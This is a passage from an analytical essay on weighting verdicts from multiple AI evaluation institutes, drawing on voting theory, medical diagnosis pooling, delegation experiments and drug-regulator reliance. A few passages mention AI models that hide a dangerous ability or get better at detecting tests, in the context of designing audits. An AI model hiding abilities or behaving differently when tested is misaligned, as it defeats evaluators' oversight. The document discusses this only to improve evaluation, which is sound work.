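- The linear rule uses k/m − ½, which is roughly proportional to the log-odds for competences near one half and never exceeds ½.
- The Bayesian rule starts with a prior for the competence itself, expressed as α imaginary correct verdicts and β imaginary wrong ones. The weight is ln[(α + k)/(β + m − k)].

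| Record | Plug-in | Linear | Bayesian, α = β = 1 | Bayesian, α = 7, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefined | Undefined | 0 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 3 | Infinite | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| 180 of 200 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 2.15 | 2.10 |

Linear weights are on a different scale from the others, so they are comparable only within their own column.

The plug-in rule gives infinite weight to a body with three correct verdicts and no mistakes, so it is safe only for long records. To be 95% sure that all five weights in a panel are within 0.5 of their true values, Berend and Kontorovich's guarantee requires over 5,000 checked verdicts for each body with a competence of 0.9. Fewer may be enough, since a standard approximation suggests about 300.

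The linear rule avoids infinite weights, but it cannot take full advantage of one outstanding body. If a body with a competence of 0.99 is grouped with three at 0.7, the log-odds rule lets it decide alone. Under the linear rule, the other three can outvote it, which raises the error rate from 1% to 3.3%. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that linear weights based on the true competences never lower accuracy by more than 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) also proposes a linear version for when competences are not reliably known.

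The Bayesian rule is the best possible if the prior is right. For a single decision, it depends only on each body's expected competence, so the width of the interval does not matter in itself, but the choice of prior can change the outcome. In the earlier example, the two bodies at 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69. With α = β = 1, the body with 18 correct verdicts gets 1.85 and should decide alone. With α = 7 and β = 3, it gets 1.61, and the other two can outvote it.

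Berend and Kontorovich tested the rules on simulated panels of five judges. In one test, they chose competences that made the linear rule perform as badly as possible, and the plug-in rule overtook it once each judge had about 13 checked verdicts. In another, they drew each competence at random between 0 and 1, and the plug-in rule overtook the linear rule at about 60 checked verdicts per judge. The Bayesian rule did best in the second test however many verdicts had been checked, but its prior exactly matched the way the competences were drawn, and a real government could not be sure of such a match.

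In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested Bayesian weights on AI judges that picked the better of two responses. On one set of 350 pairs, the combined vote of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time with equal weights and 73.9% with Bayesian weights. Using only the best three judges raised accuracy to 80.3%. If the weights had been exact and the errors independent, dropping 35 judges could not have helped, so correlated errors are a likely explanation.

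Li nevertheless recommends keeping weak judges when the aim is a reliable probability and about 30 or more cases with known answers are available to recalibrate the panel. The evidence for this is harder to accept, because the recalibrated scores imply that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, surprisingly high for a panel that was right about three quarters of the time.

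### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If nobody has checked the verdicts, the pattern of agreement between bodies still contains some information. Suppose three independent bodies test the same models, and each is equally accurate whether or not there is a danger. Let c_ij be twice the rate at which bodies i and j agree, minus one. Then

c_ij = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

and therefore

(2p_1 − 1)² = c_12 × c_13 / c_23

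If body 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of models, and they agree with each other on 58%, the values of c are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The formula gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so body 1 has a competence of 0.9 and the others have 0.7. Two bodies would not be enough, because they would give only one agreement rate for two unknown competences. The calculation also has a mirror-image solution, with competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and ruling it out requires assuming that the bodies are mostly better than a coin flip.

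Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979. It repeats two steps:

1. Using the current estimates of the judges' accuracy, calculate how probable each answer to each question is.
2. Compare every judge's answers with those probabilities to get new estimates of accuracy.

The process stops when the estimates no longer change. In the original version, each judge can have a different error rate for each possible true answer.

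*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version to nine small language models and 1,560 questions. It compared weights estimated from agreement alone with weights based on an answer key, both when each model gave one answer and when each gave a distribution over answers based on eight samples.

| What each model supplied | Equal weights | Weights from an answer key | Weights from agreement |
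|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| A distribution over answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Weights based on agreement worked about as well as weights based on the answer key. But the best single model was right 75.0% of the time, more often than any combination of single answers. An institute's yes-or-no verdict is closer to a single answer than to a distribution, so the experiment gives some support to deferring to the best judge, at least for someone who can identify it. The method's confidence was far too high, averaging 99.1% for answers that were right 76.9% of the time.

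AI institutes also face the obstacle of having too little data. Rozza and colleagues estimated their weights from about 780 questions. In the example with three bodies, the c value of 0.16 would have a margin of error of about 0.43 if it were estimated from 20 shared models, which makes the estimate useless.

Other methods also use the bodies' opinions in place of an answer key. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) describes earlier proposals to score each voter by how often they agree with the majority and to adjust the weights repeatedly. Eyal Baharad and co-authors developed an approach of this kind for voting records. In another proposal, the experts rate one another, and ratings from highly rated experts count for more, much as Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages.

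Abramowitz and Mattei show that even a mediocre reference can be useful for weighting experts. In their example, five experts have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rule is to follow the last expert, who is right 90% of the time, while equal votes are right 82% of the time. If the experts are instead weighted by how often they agree with someone who is right only 60% of the time, they all look less competent than they are, but their order is preserved. The strongest expert is then outvoted only when the other four all disagree with them, and the group is right 89.8% of the time.

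### How shared errors distort the estimates

That result holds only if the person who sets the weights is independent of the experts. A person who uses the same methods as some of the experts will overrate those experts.

The three-body formula can rank the bodies in the wrong order when two of them share a pipeline. Suppose body A has a competence of 0.9, while B and C have 0.7 and always agree because they share a pipeline. A still agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The formula then gives B and C a competence of 1, and A only 0.66. Somebody who used these estimates would always follow the shared pipeline.

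B and C need not share all their errors. The formula ranks both of them above A once the correlation between their errors exceeds about 0.19. The average correlation among Kohli's nine AI judges was 0.39. On that set of questions, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another set, the method was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority.

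Scores based on agreement with the majority and ratings by peers have the same weakness. If an institute runs longer tests than the others and so finds dangers they miss, its greater accuracy would lower its agreement score. Peers might rate it more fairly if they read its methods, but institutes with similar methods could rate one another highly.

Repeating a test does not reveal a shared or systematic error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied several automatic evaluators to the same 2,160 runs by AI agents. One evaluator, an AI judge, gave the same verdict on a second reading 98% of the time, yet it persistently differed from the benchmark's own scoring.

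Disagreement between evaluation bodies can prove that at least one is inaccurate. If one body reports a danger in each of 25 models and another reports it in none of them, they cannot both be right more than half the time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning into an alarm that can show, without an answer key, that at least one judge is below 50% accuracy. Bodies that share a mistake will not set it off.

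### The case for equal weights

Given these difficulties, one option is to stop estimating competence and count every body equally. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that adding up relevant predictors with equal weights, after putting them on the same scale, often predicted new cases about as well as using weights fitted to past data. Economists have similarly found that a simple average of forecasts often beats a combination whose weights are optimal in theory, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces more error than the right weights would remove.

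*Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) quotes the forecaster J. Scott Armstrong's advice to use equal weights "unless you have strong evidence to support unequal weighting". Martini and Sprenger add that track records may not be comparable. If an economist has a good record of predicting inflation and a political scientist has a good record of predicting revolutions, it is unclear which record matters more for predicting China's growth over 50 years. However, the studies behind Armstrong's advice did not use specialist knowledge, and Martini and Sprenger think unequal weights are easier to justify where experts clearly know more than laypeople.

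In large groups, the choice of weights may hardly matter. Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) simulated large groups in *One person, one weight* and found that the best weights were almost always equal or nearly equal, and that weighted voting almost always gave the same answer as a simple majority. A government with three or five reports cannot rely on this result.

Equal weights do the most harm when one body is far better than the rest. If one body has a competence of 0.95 and four have 0.6, a simple majority is wrong 19.6% of the time, nearly four times as often as the strongest body alone. But a gap that large is easy to detect. After 20 checked verdicts each, a body at 0.6 would match or beat the record of the one at 0.95 only about 0.3% of the time. A body at 0.7 would match or beat one at 0.75 more than 40% of the time, but confusing those two would do little harm. A short record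 can therefore be enough to show whether one body is far ahead, though not to determine the weights precisely.

*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that, for independent and unbiased numerical estimates, weights that each lie between the equal weight and the optimal one always beat the plain average. If two estimates have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the 1.00 of the stronger estimate alone. The optimal weights, 0.8 and 0.2, reduce the variance to 0.80, and weights halfway between optimal and equal reduce it to 0.91.

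Moving log-odds weights towards their average can make a vote less accurate. If three bodies have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, moving the weights halfway lets the two weaker bodies outvote the strongest when they agree. The vote then matches a simple majority, which is less accurate here than deferring to the strongest body.

Another compromise is to limit how large or small a weight can be. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives every voter a weight of at least one, plus an amount loosely related to competence, with a ceiling and some random error. With an unlimited number of voters, such weights can lead the vote to the right answer even when most voters are worse than a coin flip. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) also sets bounded weights, based on each member's score in an assessment. In a small panel,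 a ceiling mainly helps by preventing one body from gaining complete control after a short run of correct answers, but a low ceiling would also stop the panel from deferring to one body when that is justified.

Weights can also adjust as results come in. Liu and Etesami (2025) point out in *Online Mixture of Experts* that standard methods for learning from feedback converge on the best single expert, which amounts to deference, even when a committee would do better. Their algorithms look for the best committee instead. All these methods need feedback on all or nearly all answers, which governments do not get about dangerous AI.

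### Which AI verdicts anyone checks

No AI institute seems to have published a record of how often its verdicts turned out to be right. Reports of danger are easier to check than clean results, which may go unchallenged for years because nobody has looked harder.

Judging bodies only by their confirmed and refuted reports of danger would be misleading. In the earlier examples, the strong body has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the small one has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, the strong body will correctly report about nine of them and raise about nine false alarms, so half its reports of danger will be right. The small body will correctly report four and raise about one false alarm, so about 82% of its reports will be right. The small body would have the better record despite missing six of the ten dangerous models.

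A fairer method is to select verdicts at random, including clean results, and re-examine the models they cover with much longer runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random audits in which every case has a known chance of selection. If auditors check every report of danger but only one in ten clean results, they can count each checked clean result ten times. The paper also warns that a judge's error rates on one AI agent may not apply to another. An institute's record on last year's models might therefore overstate its accuracy on new ones, especially if these are better at detecting tests.

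### Scoring evaluators on planted cases

Auditors could give evaluators cases with known answers instead of waiting for the truth to emerge. The risk analyst Roger Cooke uses this approach for human experts. Before asking engineers about the safety of a nuclear plant, for example, an assessor gives them "seed questions" about its components and materials, to which only the assessor knows the answers. Each engineer's score determines how much weight their judgment gets.

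An AI version could use pairs of models, one trained to have a dangerous ability that it does not readily show and the other without it. Each institute would test them without knowing which was which or seeing other institutes' results. About 35 models of each kind would be enough to estimate a sensitivity and specificity near 0.9 to within 0.1. Because all the institutes would test the same models, the results would also show which mistakes they share.

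Seventy full evaluations would be expensive, so auditors might start by testing parts of the process. They could plant cheating in the records of some runs and count how often reviewers catch it, or score automated graders on answers that experts have already marked. But good reviewers and graders don't make up for poor elicitation, so these scores would not measure an institute's overall competence.

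Martini and Sprenger note that Cooke's method assumes performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the real problem. For AI, an ability that auditors deliberately trained into a model might be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Institutes might also recognise the planted models and test them with unusual care. Auditors could make this less likely by mixing the planted models with ordinary work. And a score on hacking cases would be weak evidence of competence in biology.

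### Budgets and self-assessment as substitutes

Without such scores, it is more defensible for a government to use a body's resources to set a Bayesian prior than to use its budget as a weight. The government could start a well-equipped body at eight imaginary correct verdicts out of ten and a poorer one at seven, and after a few dozen checked verdicts the records would matter more than the starting points. Budget weights could imply a much larger difference. AISI's funding is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and in log-odds terms a weight eight times as large could mean a competence of 0.96 for one and 0.6 for the other, a gap that nothing in the two budgets justifies.

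Letting the bodies state their own competence is riskier. A body that reports a competence of 0.99 instead of 0.9 more than doubles its weight. Self-reports can do harm even when no body is seeking influence. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* finds that overconfidence in one's own ability relative to the group usually makes the group's estimate worse. Bodies could instead submit a probability with each verdict, and auditors could compare those probabilities with the results on planted cases. A body that claimed 99% certainty but was wrong one time in ten would then lose weight.

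## Whether people defer too much or too little in experiments

People combining several opinions seldom calculate log-odds weights. In voting experiments, they hand their votes to experts more often than they should. But when two people must reach a joint answer, they tend to treat each other as equals even if one is clearly better. Studies of medical diagnosis address the simpler question of whether pooling opinions would beat relying on the best person in the group.

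### Pooled medical diagnoses

The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a study by Ralf Kurvers and his colleagues, who used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that over 140 doctors had made for earlier research. They combined the diagnoses of groups of doctors in two ways, by taking the diagnosis that most of the group had given and by taking the diagnosis of its most confident doctor.

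Combining a group's diagnoses could beat relying on its best doctor only if the doctors were similarly accurate, and gave worse results when their accuracy differed too much. This held across group sizes and however accurate the best doctor was, as expected from the theoretical condition for deference. For example, if the best of three doctors is right 80% of the time and the other two are as accurate as each other, a majority vote beats the best doctor only if those two are each right more than two thirds of the time.

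*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) reports the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. It recommends pooling ratings when nobody knows how accurate each rater is, because a group usually does better than its average member.

Pooling can also reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms using a majority rule and two quorum rules, which call a patient back if enough radiologists recommend it. All three rules detected more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. A single radiologist who called patients back more readily would detect more cancers but raise more false alarms.

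A group can be more accurate than one person with more expertise. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled the ranked diagnoses that doctors and medical students had given for online cases. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields.

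In *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard and colleagues, 2024), giving every general practitioner's diagnosis equal weight was more accurate than relying on the average doctor, but picking the most senior doctor's diagnosis lowered accuracy. Past performance is more useful than seniority. When Hasan and colleagues (2024) compared ways of combining people's classifications of skin lesions, the best methods selected the top performers and weighted their answers by past accuracy.

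None of these doctors had to decide whether to defer to a colleague. The researchers combined the doctors' judgments afterwards, so the results are evidence about the rules for combining judgments, not about how people behave when they disagree.

### Pairs who share their confidence

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2010 experiment in which pairs of people had to agree. Each person briefly saw two displays, one after the other, each with six striped patches arranged in a circle. In one display, a single patch had a slightly different contrast, and they had to say which display it was in. The partners first answered privately. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

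Pairs were more accurate together than the better partner was alone when both had similar visual sensitivity on this task, but not when one partner was much less sensitive than the other.

The first result is consistent with the earlier theorem that a second verdict cannot improve a decision when both kinds of error are equally likely and equally bad. That theorem covers only yes-or-no verdicts, and these partners could also say how sure they were. Suppose two people each feel sure half the time, and are right 95% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure, or 80% overall. If they always follow the surer partner, and either one when they are equally sure, they are right 87.5% of the time, because both are unsure in only a quarter of cases.

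Sharing confidence works less well when the partners' abilities differ. Suppose each partner's impression of the contrast is the true difference, d, plus a random error of typical size σ, and let a partner's sensitivity, s, be 1/σ. The ideal method weights each impression by 1/σ², which gives the pair a sensitivity of

√(s₁² + s₂²)

This is always higher than the better partner's sensitivity, provided that the other partner can see anything at all. But the method requires both partners to communicate what they saw and, separately, how reliable their eyesight is. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people communicate only the ratio of the two, the impression divided by σ, which they express as a degree of confidence. Adding two such ratios gives an average of d(s₁ + s₂) with a random error of size √2. The pair's sensitivity is then

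(s₁ + s₂)/√2

The pair's predicted sensitivity exceeds the better partner's only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better partner's. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* gives the threshold in the 2010 experiment as 0.4. Pairs below that threshold did worse than their better member.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger = 1) | Pair, ideal weighting | Pair, adding up confidence |
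|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

Partners of similar ability lose almost nothing by sharing only their confidence. In the last row, the stronger partner would do better to ignore the other.

Conversation may help unequal partners somewhat. *Does interaction matter?* compares discussion with a rule that always adopts the more confident partner's answer without any discussion. The two were equally accurate when the partners were about equally reliable, but discussion was more accurate when one partner was more reliable, because people took account of how credible their partner's confidence was. But according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), pairs in later experiments by Asher Koriat kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading,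 and then did worse than one person alone.

### Partners who treat each other as equals

Experimenters in Denmark, Iran and China measured how much weight people gave a partner's opinion relative to their own in a visual task, and compared it with the best possible weight. Participants gave the two opinions nearly equal weight regardless of differences in skill, even after explicit feedback about the gap, and even when they could earn money by making the pair more accurate. The weaker partners therefore deferred too little, and the stronger ones too much.

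This equality bias can make a pair much less accurate. If one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will be right 75% of the time. They would be right 90% of the time if they always followed the stronger partner.

*Making better decisions in groups* (2017) suggests that people may treat others as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. Members of small groups also tend to match one another's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability. Ability can also be hard to judge without earlier interactions or immediate feedback, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the bias persisted when people received feedback.

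### Votes handed to experts

A poorly informed voter can sometimes help a committee by abstaining, because the vote matters only when it changes the result, and it may then overrule somebody who knows more. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. Morton and Tyran (2011), in *Let the experts decide?*, tested it in committees whose members had information of unequal quality. When the gap was large, the less informed members mostly abstained, which was best for the committee. But many of them also abstained when the gap was smaller and the committee would have done best if everyone had voted, so in those cases they deferred too much.

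Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, compared abstention with delegation, in which a voter gives their vote to an expert. Their first experiment had 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, and each participant received a message naming one of the colours. Experts' messages were correct 70% of the time. Other participants' messages had an accuracy drawn at random between 50% and 70%, and everyone knew the accuracy of their own messages. Groups had either five members, one of them an expert, or fifteen members, three of them experts. Everybody in a group earned more if the group chose the right box.

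In a group of five, non-experts should delegate only if their own message is less than 54.3% accurate. If everyone follows this rule, about one non-expert in five will delegate. The table shows what happens at other delegation rates, assuming that all non-experts use the same cutoff and that those who don't delegate vote for the colour in their message.

| Share of non-experts who delegate | Chance that the expert controls a majority of the votes | Accuracy of the group |
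|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.717 |
| 21.5% (the best rate) | 20% | 0.731 |
| 43% (twice the best rate) | 58% | 0.723 |
| 75% (three and a half times) | 95% | 0.704 |
| All | 100% | 0.700 |

A few delegated votes help, because they come from people who know almost nothing. But once two people have delegated, the expert has three of the five votes, so the remaining members' information no longer affects the outcome.

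Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have across both group sizes. Even when their messages were at least 65% accurate, they delegated 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% of the time in groups of fifteen. They abstained much less often. Their overall abstention rate was close to the best rate of 40%, and when their messages were that accurate, they abstained 9% and 13% of the time, respectively.

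The effect on the groups' decisions was small and not statistically significant. Delegated voting and a simple majority gave the same answer more than 70% of the time, which left few decisions on which to compare them. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from the real ones, and looked only at decisions on which the two rules differed. The simple majority was right more often than delegated voting in about 70% of the simulations with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than voting that allowed abstention in only 44% and 31% of the simulations, respectively.

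These simulations are suggestive, but they reuse the same participants and cannot replace a larger experiment. Excessive delegation only partly explains the poor result. As the table shows, a group that delegated at twice the best rate would still beat a simple majority if its members did everything else correctly. The real participants also used different cutoffs, and about 10% of their votes went against their own messages.

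### When nobody knows the accuracies

Participants might have delegated so often because they saw two numbers, such as 55% for themselves and 70% for the expert, and chose the larger. Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment without the numbers. In it, 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second. Either 5% or 3% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which. The experts were the participants in the top fifth of their group over the previous 40 tasks.

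Delegation was again more common than abstention, and more than twice as common in groups of five. The simple majority was right more often than delegated voting in 87% of simulations with groups of five, 97% with groups of fifteen and 95% with a group of 125. Abstention did nearly as well as the simple majority.

Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. In the easier version of the task, they thought on average that they were right 58% of the time (the true figure was 59%) and that the experts were right 71% of the time (the true figure was 63%). A mistake of that size can change the best rule. If one member of a group of five is right 63% of the time and the others 58%, the log-odds weights are 0.53 and 0.32, and a simple majority is optimal. If the expert were right 71% of the time, the expert's weight would be 0.90, and the best rule would be to follow the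 expert unless all four others disagreed.

Still, overrating the experts doesn't explain why people delegated more than they abstained, since the difference remained after adjusting for beliefs. The researchers suspect people compare themselves with the expert and forget about the other voters. That comparison would give the right answer in a group of two, but in a larger group each person who delegates also removes a piece of independent information. Abstaining may prompt people to think about who will vote in their place, and it leaves the remaining voters with one vote each.

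Other experiments give similarly modest support for delegation. Mooers and colleagues describe one by Adam Berinsky and co-authors, in which people who knew one another answered general-knowledge questions and could choose delegates. Votes tended to go to more competent people, but the groups were not significantly more accurate than a simple majority vote. In an earlier experiment by Robert Sorkin and colleagues (1998), small groups decided whether a display contained a signal or only noise. The groups were less accurate than the ideal combination of their members' judgments, and a simple majority was the most accurate rule.

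### Whether the findings conflict

The voting experiments found too much deference and the experiments with pairs found too little, partly because the right amount differed between them. When the members of a pair share only their verdicts and both kinds of error are equally bad, the weaker member should always defer. In Mooers and colleagues' groups of five, only about one non-expert in five should. Somebody who deferred half the time in both situations would defer too little in the pair and too much in the group. People respond to differences in accuracy, since participants with more accurate messages delegated less, but they may not respond strongly enough to the size of the group.

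Knowing the accuracies seems to matter less than one might expect. People delegated often whether or not they had exact numbers, and feedback did not remove the equality bias.

The social setting is a more likely explanation. Voters in the delegation experiments gave their votes to someone the experimenters had labelled an expert, and did not have to argue with anyone. People who work with a single partner may be reluctant to insist that they are better, or to admit that they are worse. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks and the choices they offered, so they cannot isolate the effect of the setting. Talking is probably not the cause by itself, because discussion helped unequal partners more than the silent rule did. Silent voting does not always lead to too much deference, either. Friederike Mengel and Javier Rivas (2017) found too little abstention in an experiment with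 uneven priors, although Mooers and colleagues say that much of the behaviour in it looked random.

### What applies to AI institutes

Small AI institutes could easily make the same mistake as the voters who delegated too much. Each might reason that a larger institute is more accurate and adopt its result. This may be sensible for any one of them, but if they all do it, their reports add no information to the larger institute's.

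Institutes are more tempted to defer than the students were, because testing costs money. Mooers and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which non-experts can pay for information as good as the expert's. Delegating saves them that money but leaves the group with less information, and in some examples the loss of accuracy outweighs the saving. An institute that wants to save money could instead abstain and state that it did not test the AI model. Readers would then not mistake a verdict copied from another institute for the result of a second test.

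Equality bias seems more likely when institutes write a joint report. National bodies may find it awkward to rank one another, and a text that every member must approve could give a weak test as much space as a strong one. Reputation could instead lead to too much deference, since the people in the dot experiment overrated those labelled as experts. A minister might likewise overrate an institute with a large budget.

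Institutes have some advantages over people in a laboratory. Partners who glimpsed a patch could not show each other what they had seen, but institutes can exchange the records of their runs and may find that one of them made a mistake. Institutes can also report the sensitivity of their test separately from their finding, information that is lost when partners express only confidence. A reader could then give little weight to a clean result from an insensitive test, however firmly the institute stated it.

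The experiments are poor evidence about how governments will behave. The participants shared one goal and bore no responsibility for the result, whereas an institute answers to its own government and may have to defend its verdict in public. A minister may be unwilling to overrule the national institute in favour of a more accurate foreign one, or may prefer to follow a famous institute because nobody would be blamed for it. Medicines regulators, which have professional staff and legal duties, are a closer comparison.

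## What happened when other regulators relied on a stronger one

Smaller regulators of medicines and aircraft have for decades had to decide how far to trust larger ones. They can seldom test a product as thoroughly as the largest authorities do, and a long review of a good drug harms patients waiting for it. Relying on a stronger regulator can therefore be worthwhile for the time it saves, even when it makes the decision no more accurate.

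### Reliance and recognition

*A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* (Sachdeva, 2024) quotes the World Health Organization's (WHO) definitions of two ways to use a foreign regulator's work. Under reliance, a regulator may give significant weight to another authority's assessment but reaches its own decision. Under recognition, it routinely accepts the other authority's decisions and treats evidence that a drug meets the other country's requirements as enough to meet its own.

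Recognition is deference, while reliance is closer to a weighted vote. But an agency that relies on another's assessment can see the reasons behind the verdict, so it can accept most of the assessment and reject one step, which no voting rule allows.

An agency that relies on another authority's assessment of a drug might check only that the drug is the same one, or it might also re-examine selected data. Agencies can also share a review. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began doing this in 2013 because, as Sachdeva explains, they all had large backlogs, high staff turnover and little capacity to assess complex products. The WHO advises agencies to rely on the original assessment where they can, since a foreign approval may itself be based on another agency's assessment.

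Agencies also need to know whom to rely on. The usual label for a trustworthy regulator was "stringent regulatory authority", which depended largely on a country's links to an international body that harmonises drug rules. The WHO is replacing it with "WHO-listed authority", a status that is meant to reflect measured performance but doesn't estimate how often a regulator is right.

### Shorter reviews in South Africa

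South Africa's medicines regulator adopted reliance in 2019. *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* lists the authorities the regulator relies on, including the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Medicines Agency and the regulators of Japan, Canada, Switzerland, Britain and Australia. In a "verification" review, staff only compare the submitted data with what the other authority approved. In an "abridged" review, they assess selected parts of the application, mainly local quality requirements and the balance of benefits and risks.

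*Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* compares the abridged route with a full review:

| Stage | Full review | Abridged review |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, manufacturing and quality data | 284 days | 125 days |
| New drugs, clinical data | 329 days | 230 days |
| New drugs, whole authorisation | 619 days | 446 days |
| Generic drugs, quality and equivalence data | 272 days | 122 days |

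Only part of the time saved came from the regulator's staff. For the manufacturing data of new drugs, their time fell by 88 days, and the time companies took to answer questions fell by 71 days. The companies may have been quicker because a foreign regulator had already asked them similar questions. Drugs on the abridged route had already been approved elsewhere, so they may also have been easier to assess. The shorter routes did not reduce the backlog of generic applications, although the regulator had hoped they would.

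The time saved also varied widely in a pilot that began in 2024, in which 19 countries received the same documents about a new use for a cancer drug. According to *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*, Oman approved it in one week instead of the standard eight months, and Thailand in three months instead of twelve. Nigeria took seven months, although its standard time is three. Fifteen countries had approved the new use by May 2025, and none of the other four had refused it.

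These studies measure speed, not accuracy. Researchers would have to follow the drugs for years to find out whether agencies that rely on another regulator make more mistakes. A pilot with a single drug cannot show whether the agencies would have noticed a bad one.

A foreign regulator's verdict can be right for its own market but wrong for a country with different conditions. Drugs degrade faster in heat and humidity, and Sachdeva notes that international guidelines on stability testing are well established for temperate and subtropical climates but not for hotter ones. Suppose a foreign authority is right about its own market 95% of the time, but local conditions reverse the correct answer for one drug in ten. If such reversals are unrelated to its errors, its verdict is right for the relying country only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). A local agency that is right 90% of the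 time would then do better to decide for itself. It would do better still to accept the foreign findings on everything that is the same in both countries and spend its own time checking how the drug holds up in the local climate.

### How often American and European drug regulators agree

The FDA and the EMA are both strong regulators, and each makes its own decisions. *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications* (2019), by officials of the two agencies, covers 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. Paquet reports that the agencies agreed on 91% of first decisions, and on 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. For generic drugs, Kadam reports 95% agreement between 2017 and 2020.

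In most of the early disagreements, the EMA approved a drug that the FDA at first declined. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, counts eight such drugs, all of which the FDA later approved. In one case, the EMA at first declined a drug, the myeloma treatment ixazomib, and then changed its decision.

According to the EMA, it and the FDA diverged most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The next most common reason was that they had different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes saw additional trials or longer follow-up. When the FDA approved a drug at the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA had seen in its first review. Each agency's first decision may have been reasonable given its evidence, so a regulator that relied on either decision needed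 to know what that evidence was.

Regulators can reach different verdicts even from identical data. In a later case that Brennan describes, the FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients in a trial made fewer hospital visits for painful crises. The EMA's committee concluded that the main study did not show that the drug reduced crises or visits.

### Agreement without accuracy or independence

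An agreement rate of 91% does not prove that both agencies are good, because even careless agencies will usually agree if they approve most applications. If each approved 95% of applications at random, independently of the other, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The study also left out of its 107 applications any drug that a company had submitted to only one of the agencies.

If we assume that the two agencies make mistakes independently and that each is as accurate on good drugs as on bad ones, they would agree 91% of the time if each were right about 95% of the time. They would also agree 91% of the time if one were always right and the other were right 91% of the time. If they shared all their mistakes, they would always agree, however accurate they were.

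The two agencies have many opportunities to make the same mistakes. Both read trials that the same company designed and ran. The EMA describes joint working groups on cancer drugs, vaccines and statistics, and a procedure in which both agencies advise a company in parallel. It presents the high agreement as a sign that this cooperation works. Cooperation may well have made both agencies better, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that a given decision is right.

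*FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 comparison of fast-tracked cancer drugs, looked at what other regulators did after an FDA approval. It classes 19 of 28 European approvals as based on the same main trials as the FDA's, though with some difference in analysis. Nine of 15 Japanese approvals also used the same trials. If such a trial were misleading, four regulators could easily approve the same useless drug.

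The study of 107 applications found only two lasting disagreements, over corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA approved both drugs, and the FDA approved neither. Ataluren's European approval in 2014 was conditional on further research. According to the EMA's *Translarna* (the drug's brand name), one later study did not confirm that the drug worked but suggested that it might help patients whose walking was steadily getting worse. A second, 18-month study of those patients found no benefit over a placebo. The European Commission then declined to renew the approval. Duchenne UK points out that this did not affect the drug's approval in Britain.

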